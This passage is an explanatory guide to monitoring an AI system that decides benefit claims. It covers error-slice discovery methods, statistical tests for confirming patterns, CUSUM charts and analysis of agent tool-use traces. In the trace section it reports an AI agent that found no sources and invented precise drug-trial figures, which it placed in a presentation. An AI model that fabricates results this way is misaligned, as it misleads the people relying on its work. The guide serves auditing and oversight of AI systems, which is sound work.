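In the third step, Domino describes the worst groups. It averages the vectors in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose vector best matches what remains. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of car photos would often just be "car". For the car classifier, the descriptions and images pointed to car interiors, off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The photos in another group seemed to have nothing in common.

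### How often Domino finds a known fault

Five plausible groups don't show how many others Domino missed, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models on data they had altered to make each model do badly on a known slice. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and introduced three kinds of fault. Some models saw very few examples of a subclass, some learned a misleading correlation, and some learned from data with many wrong labels in one subclass.

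One test of Domino used celebrity photos selected so that people with glasses usually also wore neckties. A model trained on these photos correctly recognised the absence of a tie in 99.1% of people without one, but in only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Domino found this slice, and the ten photos it ranked highest all showed people with glasses and no tie.

Overall, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. In the tests on photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of fault. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the planted faults, an office that runs it and finds nothing has only weak evidence that no such faults exist.

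That figure may slightly understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can have real weaknesses besides the planted one, and Domino got no credit for finding those. But when the planted weakness was a misleading correlation in photographs, Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorted cases into the cells of the confusion matrix. This makes sense because, if a model has learned to associate glasses with ties, most of the people it wrongly labels as wearing a tie will be wearing glasses. Similarly, a large share of the invented office's wrong refusals would involve foreign payslips.

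Domino needs only outputs from the AI, so the office could run it on a system bought from a vendor. The AI is 24 points less accurate on foreign-income claims, which exceeds the 10-point minimum drop that Eyuboglu and colleagues set for their trained models. Domino also needs the right answer for every case, which is harder to provide. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled images for each search, whereas the office knows the right answer for 600 claims, or 24 for each of 25 groups.

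### Errors with the same source in the training data

Two errors can look alike but have different causes. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a coherent group as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason", where the reason lies in the model's training data.

Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on one case would change if developers removed a particular training example and trained the model again. For a training example $z'$ and a tested case $z$, the estimate is

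$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the model is, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which its internal settings would have to move to change that error, and $H$ describes how $L$ curves around the current settings. A case's full list of influences has as many entries as there are training examples. Wang and colleagues compress it to about 100 numbers, the influence embedding, and group the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each case to the nearest of $K$ centres.

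In the simplest version, which looks only at the model's last layer, two cases tend to join the same group when this product is large:

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \times x^{\top}x'$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of a case, $y$ is the right answer and $p$ is the set of probabilities the model gave to each answer. If the model gave refusal a 90% probability on each of two valid claims, the first factor for that pair is 1.62. The factor is 0.18 if one of these claims is paired with a valid claim for which the model gave payment a 90% probability, and −1.62 if it is paired with an invalid claim for which the model gave payment a 90% probability. The method therefore separates errors by direction without a weight like $\gamma$.

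Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a program that sorted 7,600 news articles into four topics and made 475 mistakes. They asked for 25 groups and found nine with at least ten articles and an accuracy of 10% or less. These nine contained more than 90% of the mistakes. In one, the program had labelled all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they named countries such as Nigeria or Ivory Coast. A program that misreads foreign payslips would be making a similar kind of error.

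The method can also list the training examples that contributed most to a group's errors. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, so that the model would learn to rely on it. About 80% of the examples found to be most responsible for the resulting errors had the added mark. Someone still has to look at the examples to work out which feature caused the errors.

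On SpotCheck, a second benchmark, the method found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the best earlier method and 64% for Domino. It also had the highest false discovery rate, at 15% compared with 7% for each of those two methods. A bigger obstacle for most offices is that the method requires access to the model's internal settings and training data. The benefits office would probably have to ask its vendor to run the analysis.

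### Errors among close neighbours

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025; published at an AI conference in 2026) proposes a direct measure of coherence. The method links each case to its nearest neighbours in the vector space. A group's manifold compactness is the number of these links between its members, divided by the number of members. It is high when the group's members are close neighbours of one another, even if the group forms a long, curved chain that would look spread out by ordinary distance.

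To find a weak slice, they give every case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i\, w_j\, q_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

The first term rewards cases with a large error $l_i$. The second rewards cases that are neighbours, with $q_{ij}$ equal to 1 if case $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of case $i$ and 0 otherwise. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which balances the two terms, and $\alpha$, the maximum share of cases the slice may contain. To find a second slice, she removes the first and runs the search again.

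Yu et al. and Wang et al. both compared their methods with Domino on planted faults from the same benchmark. The table gives the share of each method's ten highest-ranked cases that belonged to the planted slice.

| Comparison | Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, photographs only | Domino | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| | Influence embeddings | 55% | 65% | 67% |
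| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| | Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Each new method beat Domino in its own paper's comparison, and Wang and colleagues' method also won five of six comparisons on medical data. But Domino's scores differ by up to 12 points between the two papers, so we can't tell from the table which new method is better. Yu and colleagues also report that their slices are the most compact, which is expected because their method maximises compactness.

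Their method suits the invented office in one respect, because it needs only a number for the size of each error, such as the difference between the recommended and the correct payment. Domino needs categories such as "pay" and "refuse". If foreign payslips resemble one another, they would be neighbours with large errors. But the search returns a group of the chosen size even when the AI has no systematic fault, so the analyst must still check how large the group's errors are.

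### Errors traced to a concept

Domino takes its descriptions from CLIP, which played no part in the decisions under study, so a phrase may fit a group well but have nothing to do with why the AI failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether a case has certain named features, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then bases its diagnosis only on those estimates.

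An analyst can change one of the model's estimates by hand and see how the answer changes. In the benefits office, the model might estimate whether a pay figure covers a whole year. If changing that estimate from "no" to "yes" turns a wrong refusal into a payment, she has found the misreading.

CB-SLICE automates this. It scores each concept by how much the final answer is expected to change when the software sets the concept to present or absent:

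$$T_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's estimated probability that concept $i$ is present, and $D$ measures the difference between the changed and the original answer. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest scores, groups the errors by the model's estimates of those concepts, and names each group after the concepts that most determine membership. It then ranks the groups, favouring compact groups that are not too small and whose errors tend to share the same wrong answer.

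Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But its formula weights each change by the model's own estimate, so if the model is almost certain that a yearly figure is monthly, the "yearly" concept scores close to zero for that claim, however much harm the mistake does. The method also can't name a concept that the model lacks, and it requires a concept bottleneck model, which few offices use.

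### Asking a language model for the cause

The evidence in a benefit claim is mostly letters, payslips and notes, which a language model can read before writing down what went wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar procedure for wrong answers by language models.

In ErrorMap, an analyst model receives one wrong answer, the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer required, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and quotes the evidence. It then identifies the first major error, since later mistakes often follow from it, and writes a short summary and a label such as "Incomplete solution set".

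The next stage merges the labels into categories. A language model reads a batch of labels and proposes categories with descriptions, revises the list as it reads more batches, and checks it for overlaps. The model then assigns every error to one category. The same process can divide a category into subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories, which covered 95.2% of the errors. The most common error was leaving out something the question required (15.6%), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%). The work took about 7,200 model calls and three hours, so an office could process 148 claims with little computing time.

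The evidence that the categories are correct is weaker than it looks. A second language model agreed with the assigned category 92% of the time, but it only had to choose between that category and another picked at random, so guessing would have scored 50%. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the labels in 25 pairs named different errors, those in 30 differed only in how specific they were, and those in the other 45 shared an underlying idea.

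The benefits office would have to change the instructions before using them. They tell the model to name general skills and leave out the subject matter, so that "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" becomes "Factual Error". The foreign-income errors could then end up under "Unit Conversion Error", along with every claim in which the AI confused weekly and monthly rent. The office needs a label that names the document and the misread fact, such as "yearly foreign salary read as monthly". The AI must also output more than the word "refuse", or the analyst model has to guess at the cause. If the output includes the income figure the AI used, the mistake is easy to see.

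### Errors, all claims or overrides

Domino and influence embeddings group right and wrong cases together, while CB-SLICE and ErrorMap use only errors. An office can also group its overrides. The choice of cases to group affects how prominent the foreign-income claims will be.

| What the invented office groups | Number of claims | With foreign income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
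| All AI errors | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| AI errors found in the audit, unweighted | 148 | 39 | 26% |
| Overrides | 600 | about 106 | 18% |

Errors alone give the strongest signal, but the office knows of only the 148 its audit found. A program that groups them should use the audit weights, or the foreign-income group will look smaller than it is.

A collection of errors also doesn't show how common a feature is among correct decisions. If 60% of the errors concern tenants, that may be because 60% of all claimants are tenants. For each large group of errors, the office has to find out how many correct decisions fit the same description.

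Grouping all 10,000 claims by content avoids this problem and doesn't require knowing the right answers. The office can then use the audited claims in each group to estimate that group's error rate. If foreign payslips form their own group, about 73 of the 600 audited claims will fall into it, and the 30% error rate will stand out. But the software may measure a much larger difference between a housing claim and a disability claim than between a foreign payslip and a domestic one. If it makes ten groups by type of benefit and the foreign-income claims are spread evenly among them, every group will have an error rate of about 8% and the fault won't show.

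In the invented office, caseworkers overrode the AI on 10.6% of foreign-income claims and 5.5% of the others, a ratio of 1.9. The AI's error rates for the two groups differ by a factor of 5.4, so the overrides show the pattern only faintly. Sorting the overrides by whether they raised or lowered the payment makes it clearer. Caseworkers caught about 81 of the 270 errors involving yearly figures, and these corrections make up 13.5% of all overrides. If the other overrides were equally likely to raise or lower a payment, the 81 corrections make up about 24% of the overrides that raised one.

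Caseworkers' reasons may help more. If half of those 81 overrides came with a note saying the figure was for the whole year, the office would have about 40 similar notes from different people, and someone could find the fault in an afternoon with a text search. A menu whose closest option is "income incorrect" would lose this detail. ErrorMap's method of merging labels could probably sort such notes, though Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested it only on causes written by a language model.

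Overrides can also reveal mistakes that caseworkers share. If many of the 210 wrong overrides cite a rule that changed last year, the caseworkers need to hear about the change, and a study of AI errors would not show this.

### When the groups mislead

Errors in the same group may have different causes. For example, a group of wrongly refused claims with high recorded incomes could include yearly salaries read as monthly and one-off bonuses read as regular pay. Correcting the salary error would leave the bonus error in place.

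A group of apparent AI errors may come from mistakes in the answers used to check the AI. In another of Wang and colleagues' nine groups of news articles, the program labelled almost all of the 139 stories as business, though most came from the science and technology section. The stories included reports on Intel's profits and a new Google product, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels treated as correct were wrong. In the benefits office, a similar group might mean that the re-reviewers had misread a rule.

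Some groups have no evident theme. The unexplained group that Domino found among the car photos may have been a coincidence, but Wang and colleagues found an odd group with a real cause. Their method grouped an image classifier's repeated errors on vine snakes with its errors on analogue clocks. The training images most responsible for these errors all contained a clock hand, which the model apparently treated as similar to a snake. The cause would have been hard to guess from the misclassified photos alone, and an office without access to the training data could not have looked it up.

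The results also depend on settings the analyst chooses. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 25 groups in their main experiments, 60 for the car photos and 30 for the neckties, and they also changed the weight on the answers. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with a larger sample and reworded instructions, the new categories matched 88% of the old ones, but with a smaller model and half the original sample, they recovered only 52%. In the benefits office, five groups might combine the foreign-income errors with every other mistake about income. Fifty groups might split the 39 audited foreign-income errors by language into groups of four or five, each too small to attract attention.

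Wang and colleagues offer one way to avoid choosing the number of groups. The analyst defines what would count as a problem, such as a group of at least 25 cases with accuracy of 40% or less, and the software keeps dividing groups until it finds some that qualify or the groups become too small. With any method, the office can run the analysis several times with different settings to see which claims stay together.

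The office should then show those claims to experienced caseworkers, along with similar claims that the AI got right, and ask what distinguishes the two groups. The answer should be a rule that someone else could apply to a new file, such as "the document was issued abroad and the pay figure covers a year". The office can use that rule to search the 9,400 claims that nobody has re-reviewed.

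## Testing whether a pattern is real and watching for change

A rule that anyone could apply to a new file may still describe a fault that doesn't exist. The office found the rule by searching for groups with many errors, and such a search favours groups that had many errors by chance. Before changing anything, the office should check whether the AI also does badly on new claims that fit the rule.

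### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose the AI were equally reliable on every kind of claim, with an error rate of 8%, and software divided 6,000 re-reviewed claims into 100 groups of 60. An average group would contain about five errors. Slightly more than half the time, though, the worst of the 100 groups would contain 11 or more, an error rate of at least 18%. An analyst could probably think of something the claims in that group had in common. But if she checked another 60 claims of the same kind, she should expect only about five errors.

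Chance also exaggerates real faults. If the AI's true error rate is 20% in each of several groups, the group ranked worst will usually be one whose sample happened to show 25% or 30%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give an example from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, on questions about long documents. Using one part of the data, they compared the model's error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties. Twenty properties showed a gap of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these gaps passed an ordinary significance test: the model's error rate was 36 points lower on material dense with names and similar phrases. In the data they had set aside, the gap was 5 points. (They caution that this doesn't prove the true gap is zero.)

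A larger sample reduces the role of luck, but a pattern can still look worse than it is because of how the cases were grouped. Domino and similar methods use the AI's mistakes to form groups, so they may put the handwritten forms that the AI misread in one group and leave those it read correctly in others. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model can do badly on a slice that software has found and still perform normally on all the cases that fit the slice's description.

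### How often people draw the right conclusion

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people interpret such groups. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photos and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results. For comparison, they made groups of errors picked at random. Each of the three approaches supplied 20 groups, four for each of five objects, such as giraffes or skis.

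Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of photos without knowing which approach had produced them. They saw 20 photos from each group, with the model's errors marked. For each group, the student described a kind of photo on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza, and marked the photos that fitted the description. Three students saw each group, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

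To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues searched the test photos for up to 40 that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough matching photos to check 136 hypotheses. Hypotheses about Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

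Earlier researchers often judged a group by whether its members clearly shared something. In this study, a clear shared feature did not make the hypothesis more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of these groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

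The study was small, and its participants were students looking at everyday photos, so experienced caseworkers reading claims might do better or worse. The checks were also approximate. In a side test on five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photos was 47% with one way of searching for them and 30% with another. The matching photos also came from the test set that the methods had already searched, so the check was better for detecting unrepresentative groups than patterns that arose by chance.

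Later user studies have mostly measured things other than correctness. Slyman (2023) reports in *VLSlice* that 22 users quickly put together coherent groups of images, but Johnson and colleagues found that coherence did not predict correctness. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) observed 13 data scientists thinking aloud as they used a new tool, and concluded that it can help people uncover surprising patterns. The tool finds groups in one part of the data and displays their error rates from another, which removes some of the exaggeration in those rates. A user can bring it back by repeatedly editing a rule until its displayed error rate looks bad.

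### A test on fresh claims

Suppose the invented office re-reviews 600 claims drawn at random from all its claims, so it needs no weights this time. Software groups 60 handwritten forms together, and the AI got 18 of them (30%) wrong.

The office first writes the pattern down as a rule, such as "the claimant filled in any part of the form by hand", and doesn't change it once new results arrive. It applies the rule to claims that nobody has re-reviewed and draws 60 at random from all those that match, including forms in neat handwriting. Experts then re-review these claims blind, mixed with others so that they can't tell which pattern the office is testing. This time they find that the AI got 12 of the 60 wrong, or 20%.

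If handwritten forms were no harder for the AI than other claims, each would have an 8% chance of an error. The probability of at least 12 errors would then be

$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{60} \binom{60}{k}\, 0.08^k\, 0.92^{60-k} \approx 0.0025$$

This one-sided binomial p-value means that about one sample in 400 would contain at least this many errors by chance alone. The same formula gives less than one in a million for the original 18 errors, but that result is not valid evidence of a pattern, because the office picked the group for having many errors.

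The fresh sample's 20% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 32%) is also the better estimate of how bad the fault is. Averaging it with the original 30% would bring back part of the exaggeration.

The result depends on the base rate, which the office knows only from an earlier audit. That audit could not rule out an overall AI error rate of 10%, which would make the p-value about 0.015 instead of 0.0025.

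### Allowing for the number of patterns tried

If the office tested 50 harmless patterns at the usual threshold of 0.05, it should expect two or three to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The handwritten forms would pass at the threshold for five clusters (0.01) but fail at the threshold for 50 (0.001), although the evidence about handwriting is the same.

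Only the patterns that the office tests on new claims count towards this number, including any it later drops. The office may have searched thousands of combinations in the old claims, but that search did not affect the errors in the new ones. It therefore makes sense to test only a short list of patterns on the new claims.

A strict threshold also makes the office miss real faults. If the AI's true error rate on handwritten forms is 20%, a fresh sample of 60 forms would confirm the pattern about two times in three at a threshold of 0.01, but only about four times in ten at 0.001. With 150 forms, it would confirm the pattern at 0.001 around nine times in ten. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits that used 80 cases to find patterns and 80 to confirm them. When the true gap in error rates was 15 points, their procedure confirmed it less than a tenth of the time. The confirmation rate reached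 80% only when the gap was about 36 points.

A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported patterns that are false, averaged over many such searches. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The office sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\, q$$

and reports the first $r$ patterns. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate it is willing to accept. Suppose it tests 50 clusters on 60 fresh claims each, and these five have the most errors:

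| Rank | Errors in 60 fresh claims | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold ($q$ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 (handwritten forms) | 12 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.0075 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Bonferroni passes two clusters and Benjamini–Hochberg passes three, including the handwritten forms. At a $q$ of 10%, the fourth would pass as well.

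The better standard depends on what the office will do with the answer. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that wrongly flagging a group is less serious than wrongly certifying that a model works well for it, so the weaker standard is enough for flags. An office can accept a few false patterns when it is only deciding which ones to investigate, but it would want stronger evidence before rebuilding its software or reopening hundreds of claims.

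The basic procedure is reliable when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, but clusters can overlap in more complicated ways. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, that allows for any kind of overlap. With 50 clusters, it would divide the thresholds in the last column by about 4.5, and the handwritten forms would no longer pass.

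Patterns proposed by language models need the same checks. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had AI systems look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the AI systems relied on their own judgment, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Madras and colleagues then reserved half of each system's queries for testing the proposed patterns on new outputs, and applied a correction with a target false discovery rate of 10%. This brought the rate down to about 10%, but the systems also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

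Their correction uses e-values, which also help with a common temptation. When 60 claims give a disappointing result, an office may want to add another 60 and test again, but with ordinary p-values each extra look gives chance another opportunity. Evidence from successive batches can instead be multiplied if the office first converts each p-value to an e-value, for instance with

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\,\kappa-1}$$

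where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With $\kappa$ = 0.5, the handwritten forms' p-value of 0.0025 becomes an e-value of about 10. For one cluster out of 50 to pass on its own at a false discovery rate of 10%, it needs an e-value of 500. A second batch with the same result would bring the product to about 100, and a third to about 1,000. The freedom to keep adding claims therefore has a price, since a single batch was enough under Benjamini–Hochberg.

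### Charting errors as they arrive

A confirmed pattern describes the AI during one period, but the AI may get worse later. To notice this, the office can keep re-reviewing a small random sample of claims and plot the results on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major practical use of the version for yes/no outcomes was tracking whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable level.

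The chart keeps a running score. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the rule for updating it after each case:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

$$W_t = \log\frac{c_A}{c_0} \ \text{ for an error}, \qquad W_t = \log\frac{1-c_A}{1-c_0} \ \text{ for a correct output}$$

Here $c_0$ is the normal error rate and $c_A$ is the lowest rate that the office considers unacceptable. Suppose the AI normally errs on 10% of claims from self-employed people, and the office wants to know if this rises to 20%. Each error then adds 0.69 to the score and each correct output subtracts 0.12. An error changes the score more because it is twice as likely at the higher rate, whereas a correct output is only slightly less likely. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct outputs doesn't hide a later rise in errors.

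In this example, the error rate doubles after the tenth claim:

| Re-reviewed claims | AI output | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Correct | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.69 |
| 5–10 | Correct | 0 |
| 11–12 | Correct | 0 |
| 13 | Wrong | 0.69 |
| 14–16 | Correct | 0.34 |
| 17 | Wrong | 1.03 |
| 18–22 | Correct | 0.44 |
| 23 | Wrong | 1.14 |
| 24–27 | Correct | 0.67 |
| 28 | Wrong | 1.36 |
| 29–30 | Correct | 1.12 |

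At the old rate, the single error no longer affects the score by the tenth claim. At the new rate, more errors occur before the score has fallen back, so it tends to rise.

The office raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit, $h$. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of limit as a balance between two average run lengths: the number of cases before a false alarm, which should be long, and the number before the chart detects a real change, which should be short. For an increase from 10% to 20%, they are roughly as follows:

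| Limit $h$ | Average claims before a false alarm | Average claims before detecting the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 30 |
| 3 | 600 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 75 |

If the office re-reviews 20 of these claims a week, a limit of 3 would produce a false alarm about every seven months and detect a doubled error rate after two or three weeks. A limit of 4 would produce a third as many false alarms but take about a week longer to detect the doubling. These are averages, and an unlucky office could wait much longer.

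Running several charts at once brings back the problem of multiple testing. With 20 charts for 20 types of claim, each with a limit of 3 and 20 re-reviewed claims a week, the office would get a false alarm about every week and a half. It could raise the limits, or respond to an alarm by drawing a fresh sample and testing it as above.

### When the AI or the claims change

A chart compares new results with a fixed normal rate, so it becomes unreliable if the mix of claims changes. The AI gets 30% of the invented office's foreign-income claims wrong. If those claims grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall error rate would rise from 8% to 13% although the AI had not changed. A change in the mix can also hide a decline in the AI's accuracy. If its error rate on foreign-income claims rose to 40% while their share fell to 5%, the overall rate would drop to 7.3%.

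Keeping a separate chart for each type of claim solves this, provided each type is common enough. Otherwise the office can adjust for risk, as hospitals do because older and sicker patients are more likely to die in surgery whoever operates. The weights then depend on each case's expected error rate, $p_t$:

$$W_t = \log\frac{R}{1-p_t+R\,p_t} \ \text{ for an error}, \qquad W_t = \log\frac{1}{1-p_t+R\,p_t} \ \text{ for a correct output}$$

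$R$ is the factor by which the odds of an error rise in the change the office wants to detect. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. With $R = 2.25$, an error on a foreign-income claim adds 0.49 to the score and an error on any other claim adds 0.74, because the office expected more errors on foreign-income claims.

The office should reset the score to zero whenever the AI is updated. If the old version's score was 2.5 and carried over, the new version's first error would push it past a limit of 3, and the office would blame the new version for the old version's mistakes. To know when to reset the score, the office has to store the version number with every decided case and ask its vendor to announce updates.

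The office should restart the score but not automatically reset the normal rate. If it calculated that rate from the new version's first few months, it would treat whatever error rate the update brought as normal. If updates are frequent, a version may be replaced before the chart can detect a problem. A version that lasts two weeks would yield only 40 re-reviewed claims, but the chart needs an average of 50 to detect a doubled error rate. The office can then re-review more claims straight after each update, and keep a second chart running across versions to show whether the service as a whole is getting worse.

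## Finding recurring faults in sequences of tool use

So far, the office has only had to judge whether the AI's recommendation on each claim was right. An AI agent takes many steps before it recommends anything. It might read a payslip, search the tax records, convert a foreign salary and calculate a payment, using a different software tool each time. An error in any of these steps can make the recommendation wrong, and a right recommendation doesn't prove that every step was correct.

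Suppose the tax-record service is down and the search tool returns an empty list instead of an error message. The agent concludes that the claimant has no other income. For most claimants this is true, so the payment is right and a blind re-reviewer finds nothing wrong. But eventually the agent will do the same for someone with a second job, and the payment will be wrong.

A faulty process can also produce a wrong result that looks right. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. One task was to compare several drugs and cite a source for each figure. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found no company filings for one drug, so it made up precise trial results. It put them in the presentation, where a banker in a hurry might well not check them.

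Error messages are a poor way to find these faults. Of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of failed tool calls, 2.3% compared with 12% for the worst. Yet bankers who rated finished work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged none of it ready to send.

### What a trace has to record

To find faults like these, the office needs a trace of each run, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) divides each step of a trace into a "thought" (the text in which the agent explains what it is about to do), an action and its result.

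All three matter because a fault can lie in the gap between them. One agent in their study, RepairAgent, had found a plausible fix for a software bug and set out to improve it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The confusion lasted until step 38. The thoughts alone would show a sensible plan, and the actions alone would show a strange submission with no explanation. Such mismatches between thought and action occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its 10 successful ones. (A thought is only what the agent wrote, and may not be the real reason for what it did.)

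The office should keep the exact wording of each tool call. Otherwise a search for the wrong claimant will look the same as a search for the right one. It should also keep each result in full, including empty ones, along with the time and the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools. Each trace also needs the claim number, so that the office can link it to the reviewer's action and the final decision. Without that link, nobody can tell whether a run ended well or badly.

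### Turning traces into sequences

Agents seldom word two tool calls exactly the same way, so the first step is to give actions of the same kind the same name. Bouzenia and Pradel used eight names for bug-fixing actions: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They matched known tools to names automatically and labelled the remaining actions by hand. They left out the actions that fitted none of the eight, about 8% of the total. Some of these were garbled commands that the agent's own software couldn't read, so the omission also excluded one kind of failure.

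An action's name should often include its result. If the office calls every search of the tax records "search", a search that finds the record looks the same as one that doesn't. Using "search, match" and "search, no match" distinguishes them. But more names mean fewer examples of each sequence. Eight names allow 4,096 different sequences of four actions, while 30 allow 810,000.

Once each trace is a list of names, the office can compare failed runs with successful ones and read some of the traces behind any difference to look for its cause.

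### Counting short subsequences

The simplest way to compare failed and successful runs is to count short stretches of consecutive actions in each group. For example, a run with the actions A, B, C, D, E contains two stretches of four, ABCD and BCDE. The office looks for stretches that are much more common in one group than in the other.

Bouzenia and Pradel looked for recurring patterns of actions in three agents that repair software: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They randomly sampled 40 runs of each agent, about ten of them successful, which gave them 120 traces with 2,822 steps. They tried sequences of four, five and six actions and chose four because that length produced the most recurring patterns.

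Successful runs tended to mix reading, explaining, fixing and testing, while failed runs tended to repeat the same few steps. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained one attempted fix after another. OpenHands' failed runs commonly had long stretches of exploring and searching, or cycles of fixing and testing with nothing in between. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of actions repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in successful runs. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 7.3% and zero.

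These results are suggestive, but the sample is small. A pattern that occurs in one run in ten, regardless of the outcome, has a 35% chance of being absent from ten successful runs. The agents are also old (RepairAgent used GPT-3.5), and Bouzenia and Pradel don't claim that repetition caused the failures.

Run length is another complication. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches a limit of 40 steps, so its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. A run of 40 actions contains 37 sequences of four consecutive actions, and a run of 22 contains 19. A failed run therefore has about twice as many chances to contain any given pattern, even if the pattern is harmless. Comparing only the first 20 steps of every run would remove this difference.

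Suppose the invented office gives an agent the claims with unclear earnings and later re-reviews 500 of its runs. The agent was wrong in 100 of them. In one pattern that stands out, the agent searches the tax records three times in a row without finding a match, then calculates the payment anyway.

| Invented agent runs | Failed | Successful | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
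| Without the pattern | 70 | 390 | 460 | 15% |
| All runs | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

Runs with the pattern fail 75% of the time, compared with 20% for all runs. The office should confirm this gap on runs it hasn't searched. So large a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance in a pattern chosen beforehand, but the office may have counted thousands of patterns to find this one.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on how many failures a remedy could prevent. If the 40 runs with the pattern had failed at the same 15% rate as the others, about six of them would have failed instead of 30. Removing the fault completely would then prevent about 24 of the 100 failures.

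### A bad habit or a hard case

Even a confirmed pattern may be a symptom of a problem rather than the cause. For example, agents search repeatedly when they can't find something, and claims with missing information are likely to be decided wrongly whatever the agent does.

Suppose that 80 of the 500 claimants have accented letters in their names, and that all 40 runs with the pattern come from this group:

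| Invented agent runs | Runs | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented name, with the pattern | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Accented name, without the pattern | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Other names, without the pattern | 420 | 40 | 9.5% |

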